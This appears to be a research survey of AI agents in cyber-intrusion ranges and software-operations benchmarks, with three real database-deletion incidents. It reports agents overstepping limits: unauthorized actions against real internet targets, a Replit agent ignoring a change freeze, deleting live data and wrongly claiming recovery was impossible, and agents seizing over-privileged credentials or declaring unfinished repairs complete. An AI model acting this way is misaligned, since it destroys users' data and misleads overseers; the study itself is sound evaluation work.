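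Newer models did better in a simulated version of the incident but still made similar choices. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause.

In a separate case, agents acted against real targets without any such misconfiguration. The AI Security Institute ran a security challenge 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

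### What success in these tests shows

An agent might complete a range because it predicts how the systems in it will behave, because it keeps trying until something works, or because the network resembles others in its training data. The number of completed runs does not distinguish well between these explanations. Suppose an agent has a two-in-three chance of getting each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones right on any try. With one try per step, it would complete the range about once in 430,000 attempts. With three tries per step, it would complete it 30% of the time, the same rate as Mythos Preview in April.

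There is better evidence that trial and error alone is not enough. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps when its token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million. If it kept gaining six steps for every tenfold increase, it would need about 40 billion tokens per attempt to average all 32 steps, even ignoring the greater difficulty of the later ones. Mythos Preview completed the range three times using at most 100 million tokens. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol could also try repeatedly without anyone stopping it, but it never succeeded.

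The agents' experiments on Zero Energy are the strongest sign that they had a usable internal model. An experiment is worth running only if different explanations predict different results, so designing one requires at least a rough idea of how the system works. Like the reverse engineers whom Votipka and colleagues observed, the agents could start with an incomplete model and get the exact details from the results. It probably helped a great deal that failed attempts had few consequences, because the agents could correct their mistakes. A network that locked them out after a few failures would require more accurate predictions from the start.

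Familiarity is harder to rule out as an explanation for the agents' success. In The Last Ones, an agent could benefit from knowing what kinds of weakness designers tend to plant. Zero Energy removed that advantage, but it still ran standard, thoroughly documented Windows software. It also had none of the forgotten machines and odd exceptions that real networks accumulate, so general knowledge may have been more useful there than in a long-established company's network. ARTEMIS's need for hints is consistent with an agent that works well on familiar patterns but misses unfamiliar ones.

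However, agents can do more than repeat known attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal hosts and on 15 real web applications. The systems found some flaws that the researchers had not included in the benchmark, including previously unknown ones in popular software. An agent can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had reported, although it may have seen many similar ones.

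A more direct test would change some of the rules an agent is used to, as researchers did when they blocked streets in the Manhattan experiment. The testers could also limit the number of attempts and have the agent write down its prediction before each command. An agent that relied mostly on familiar patterns should then make many more wrong predictions, while one that relied on retries should fail once attempts were limited.

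### Earlier claims of incapacity

Several earlier judgments about agents' limits are now out of date. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reported that models commonly did well on individual tasks but failed to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Complete runs of The Last Ones show that this is no longer generally true of the best models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found the same trend in the company's own scenarios, where average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Even GPT-6 Astra, however, still often fails at long tasks.

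Performance on Cooling Tower did not stay limited either. The institute has also underestimated models in its forecasts. It expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

LeCun's statement that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions is also hard to reconcile with agents that design useful experiments on unfamiliar networks. He thinks current systems mostly replay what people already know, but he makes an exception for software. The institute's description of the Astra models' "original and experimental security research" supports that exception. He could still be right about physical environments, which these tests did not examine.

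Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the "Elite" challenges in Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, though GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those in the next category down, "Hard". The question the institute left open in April has been only partly answered. Agents can now defeat automatic security controls on a small, carefully built network, but Zero Energy did not test them against people trying to remove them from the network.

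## How AI agents perform in software operations

Software operations tasks test more directly than intrusion tasks whether an agent can predict side effects. An agent that runs a company's software has to do its work without breaking anything else, including parts it can't see, whereas an agent that breaks into a test network usually loses no points for the damage it does. The best models of late 2026 still fail many operations tasks.

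### World of Workflows

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on side effects that they don't see. Its environment runs on ServiceNow, a commercial product that companies use to manage staff records, equipment, support requests and expenses. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules, which change a record as soon as some condition holds, and 55 active workflows, longer automatic processes that can alter many tables. An agent has 108 tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting records.

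In one example, a workflow lowers a user's security clearance by one level if the user holds more than three assets, such as laptops. When that happens, a second workflow removes any of the user's assets that require a higher clearance than the new one. Suppose an agent has to give user X two more assets, D and E, and must never assign an asset that requires a higher clearance than the user has. In the table, which uses invented levels, A and B require clearance 1, and C, D and E require clearance 3.

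| Event | What the agent sees | X's clearance | What X holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | A, B, C |
| The agent assigns D | Success | 3 | A, B, C, D |
| The first workflow runs | Nothing | 2 | A, B, C, D |
| The second workflow runs | Nothing | 2 | A, B |
| The agent assigns E | Success | 2 | A, B, E |

X has three assets, but the agent now believes that it has five assets and clearance 3. Assigning E broke the rule, and neither workflow will correct the violation, because X no longer holds more than three assets and the clearance has not changed again. Both success messages were accurate, since each assignment went through.

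The benchmark has 234 tasks in four groups. Unless noted, the scores in the table are for models that were not given a log of database changes.

| Group | Tasks | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | 50 | Complete about 13 steps without breaking a constraint | 2% to 8% |
| Constraint understanding | 50 | Read a record of actions and name the broken constraint and the action that broke it | 4% to 6%, or 24% to 42% with the log |
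| Audit prediction | 67 | Predict the database changes that one to five actions cause | 18% to 22% average overlap |
| Action prediction | 67 | Work out the actions from the database changes | 18% to 28% completely right |

Overlap is the number of changes the model predicted correctly, divided by the number of distinct changes that it predicted or that actually happened. If six changes happen and a model predicts four, two of them correctly, the overlap is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost points mostly by predicting too few changes. The task was hard, since a single update in one of the paper's examples caused 88 logged changes across four tables.

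Some of the other errors are weaker evidence of how well the models understand the system. In action prediction, the models chose the right tool about 80% of the time but often got its inputs wrong. In 73.5% of the cases where they got a user's identifier wrong, they had given the username instead of the internal code, which an agent at work could usually look up.

### What a log of changes added

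Gupta and colleagues ran the agentic tasks once with the agent seeing only its tools' replies, and once with it also seeing a log of each database change. The log gave the table, column, old value and new value. In the results table, "clean" success means reaching the goal without breaking any constraint.

| Model | Success, replies only | Clean success, replies only | Success with log | Clean success with log |
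|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to seven times comes from GPT-5.1, whose clean successes rose from one task to seven. Its plain success rate rose by less than 50% in relative terms. The 50 tasks are variations on only ten templates, so those seven may represent just a few kinds of problem.

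Averaged over the four models, clean success rose from 5% to 18.5%, so the log removed about one in seven failures. For Sonnet 4.5, which gained the most, it removed a little over a quarter of failures.

Not all the remaining failures were failures of reasoning, because the log showed what the workflows had done but not the rules they followed. An agent could see X's clearance fall after it assigned D, in time to avoid assigning E, but it could not learn from the log beforehand that assigning a fourth asset would lower X's clearance. The log also gave the models much more text to keep track of.

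The constraint understanding tasks partly separate these problems. When a recording contained only one violation, models identified it 70% to 80% of the time with the log and 10% to 20% without it, so missing information explains most failures to recognize a single violation after it happened. Planning to avoid violations was much harder, even with the log. Some agentic tasks were impossible to complete without breaking a constraint. The models had instructions to report such cases, but no model recognized one.

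These models all date from 2025, and the study did not compare them with people. An office worker who saw only the word "success" might well have assigned E too.

### Diagnosing and repairing running systems

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running. AI agents scored low on early tests of this work. In *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025), agents resolved 11.4% of the SRE scenarios. Another early benchmark, OpenRCA, has 335 cases from telecom, banking and market systems, according to *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026). In OpenRCA, an agent has to name the root cause from recorded data, so it can't test a guess by changing the system.

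A revised version of ITBench also uses recordings. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a model investigates 59 incidents and lists the components that caused each one. It scores zero on an incident if it misses a cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so naming the true cause and one wrong component scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May with 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra was not among the top three and took the fewest turns, 12.9 per task, though longer investigations had not generally helped earlier models, which tended to add wrong components to their lists.

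Live systems let an agent experiment, but they are hard to turn into fair tests. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that in ITBench and AIOpsLab, an older live benchmark, an agent could find the program causing the fault and turn it off. Repeatedly restarting components was enough to pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. Their own benchmark, SREGym, hides the source of its faults and checks whether the system has recovered. In each of its 90 problems, an agent has to explain the failure and then repair it.

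The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did both in 60.7% of runs. That fell to 53.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, because agents tended to blame the first odd thing they found. On 13 new kinds of failure, it succeeded in 28.2% of runs without the disturbances and, unexpectedly, 48.7% with them, which shows how unreliable results from 13 problems are.

One of the new problems simulated a disk that sometimes returned read errors. Claude Code and Stratus, a specialized SRE agent, blamed the application in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk, although language models have surely read that disks fail. Other problems involved overloads that sustain themselves after the original trigger has gone, as in the EC2 part of the AWS outage. These have two interacting causes, and no agent identified both.

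### Repairs that don't last

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 incidents in three business applications that kept receiving traffic. An agent had an hour to find and repair the fault. A repair passed only if the service performed normally for the next three minutes, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the original trigger, and the agent had not damaged protected data or changed anything outside its permitted scope.

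GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of runs on average and 64.3% at its best setting. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%, Claude Fable 5.1 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37%. The table shows what went wrong in the ten models' 1,948 failed runs. A run can fall into more than one category.

| Failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger | 40% |
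| The agent declared the repair finished while the service was still performing badly | 39% |
| The agent changed something it did not have permission to change | 23% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 16% |

Agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. Of those that failed, about half did so because the service had not recovered, for instance because a backlog was still draining or the fault had left duplicate records. Most of the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept making changes after the correct one. For example, some agents fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it too far.

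More reasoning did not help much. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled. The agents could also have seen from their metrics and logs that the service had not recovered.

Knowing where a fault is doesn't always lead to a valid repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), five models identified the affected service in 88% to 100% of cases involving DNS, which translates names into network addresses, but none proposed a valid repair in any of those cases. SREGym's agents, however, repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. Some recognized a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others kept trying until something worked. With Sonnet 4.6, Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a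 right one, so trial and error partly made up for the lack of an accurate model of the failure.

That takes time, which operators don't always have. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once, and removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for linking alerts to faults and locating their causes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A simple rule-based program without a language model came second. The deadline explains part of the low repair rate, because successful repairs typically took about seven minutes or more. The study also tested only two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

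### Three deleted databases

Agents have also damaged systems that people depended on. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but he reported that the agent deleted the application's live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then incorrectly told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), which relies on accounts from the people involved.

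Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Alexey Grigorev, founder of the education site DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to update a new website in early 2026. The work involved Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a file listing what it manages. That file was out of date. The agent used Terraform to destroy what was on the list, which deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy the agent could not reach.

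The third case happened that April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that this caused a 30-hour outage. The agent had been working on a test version of the system when a credential failed. In an unrelated file, it found another with far more power than the task required. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and changed its system to delay deletions.

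| Case | Wrong belief about the system | Excessive permissions | Ignored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Afterwards, the agent said that recovery was impossible | It could delete live data during a freeze | It ignored the freeze |
| DataTalks.Club | The list of equipment was out of date | It could destroy the database and its backups together | The accounts center on the stale list, not on a broken rule |
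| PocketOS | The agent apparently assumed the deletion would affect only the test version | The credential it found could delete live data and backups | It broke a rule against guessing |

The evidence of what the agent believed in the PocketOS case is weak. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* takes its title from an explanation the agent wrote when Crane confronted it, and language models can write plausible explanations of their mistakes that don't describe what happened. The DataTalks.Club case is the clearest example of a wrong belief, which came from an external record that nobody had updated.

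Narrower permissions could have prevented all three deletions. Better predictions might have prevented the second and third, but probably not the first, because an agent doesn't need a model of a database to obey an instruction not to change it.

Permissions have limits too. Kaya and colleagues had small language models carry out risky database tasks with either the default permissions or the narrower ones that database makers recommend. On four of the eight systems, narrower permissions hardly reduced the loss of original records, because the agents could still delete individual rows. Much like the agent at PocketOS, agents in 24 of 4,032 trials with narrow permissions also found and used a more powerful credential, which the researchers had planted. Backups worked better in a separate test with scripted mistakes on four systems, where the makers' minimum backup arrangements undid every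 loss of protected records.

Vague instructions add to the risk. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 versions of 69 routine tasks, some of which asked the agent to delete something like "the old one" when several things matched. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made them more cautious. An agent in this position needs to notice that it doesn't know which object the user means and ask, which doesn't require predicting how the system will respond.

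### Missing models or missing instruments

Agents may fail at operations because they can't predict how a system will behave, or because they lack tools that human operators have. World of Workflows provides evidence for both. The log of changes helped every model. A human administrator could also have read the workflows' rules, which the agents could not do. With those rules and a copy of the system to practice on, the agents might have done much better.

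Other work also suggests that instruments matter. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that diagnosis systems did better on OpenRCA when they also received a list of unusual measurements, a description of the system and access to suitable tools. They received all three together, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

But a lack of instruments can't explain all the failures. The World of Workflows agents had tools for reading records, so they could have looked up X's clearance before assigning E. They didn't know to check because they didn't expect the first assignment to change the clearance. Knowing when to check requires at least a rough model of what might have changed. The SREGym agents that never considered the disk had a similar problem.

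Right answers can also make an agent's understanding look better than it is. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that, in a newer version of OpenRCA, many correct diagnoses lacked proper support in the evidence. Fu and colleagues cite another benchmark in which models named the right cause 76% of the time but had the evidence to establish it only 38% of the time.

Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults in DBA-Bench, a set of 106 faults in PostgreSQL databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not which explanation for the gap is right, because the administrators had both years of experience and familiar tools. A better experiment would give people and agents the same tools, then remove the tools one at a time.

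Many of the agents in Incident-Arena made the right changes, then stopped too soon or went on to break something, even though they had instruments to check the result. They may have had a good enough model of the fault but a poor one of recovery, including how long a backlog takes to clear and what damage remains after its cause is gone. Another possible explanation is that they didn't check.

### Operations and intrusion as tasks

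GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs on Zero Energy and in 59% of its runs on Incident-Arena, but the two tests measure different things.

| | Intrusion tests | Operations tests |
|---|---|---|
| Success | One working route to the goal | The service recovers and stays healthy |
| Side effects | Usually don't count | Can turn a correct repair into a failure |
| Failed attempts | Usually harmless to the attacker if nobody is watching | Can damage the system being repaired |
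| Evidence of success | Clear, such as gaining an administrator's powers | Can be misleading, because a service may seem healthy before it has recovered |
| Access | The agent has to gain it | The agent has much of it from the start |

The same world model can be good enough for intrusion and far too poor for operations. Suppose an agent's predictions are right 60% of the time. An intruder with five independent routes, who needs just one to work, will succeed 99% of the time. An operator who has to make five independent changes, all of them safe, will succeed 8% of the time. This example is simplified, because real routes and changes are rarely independent and an intrusion also has many steps that must all work.

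Side effects explain only part of the gap. Agents passed 59% of the Incident-Arena runs in which they made every correct change. Even if every run that failed a safety check had passed, the rate would have been 79%. Time also matters. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, while Incident-Arena allowed one hour. Running out of time or steps caused between a quarter and a third of the GPT-6 models' failures there.

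An intruder's goals also affect how much it has to predict. One that wants to disrupt a company may not care which other services stop working, but one that wants to remain unnoticed must, because a service that suddenly fails can lead an engineer to investigate. In a guarded network, an intruder can lose its access because of side effects or failed attempts, so intrusion there has more in common with operations.
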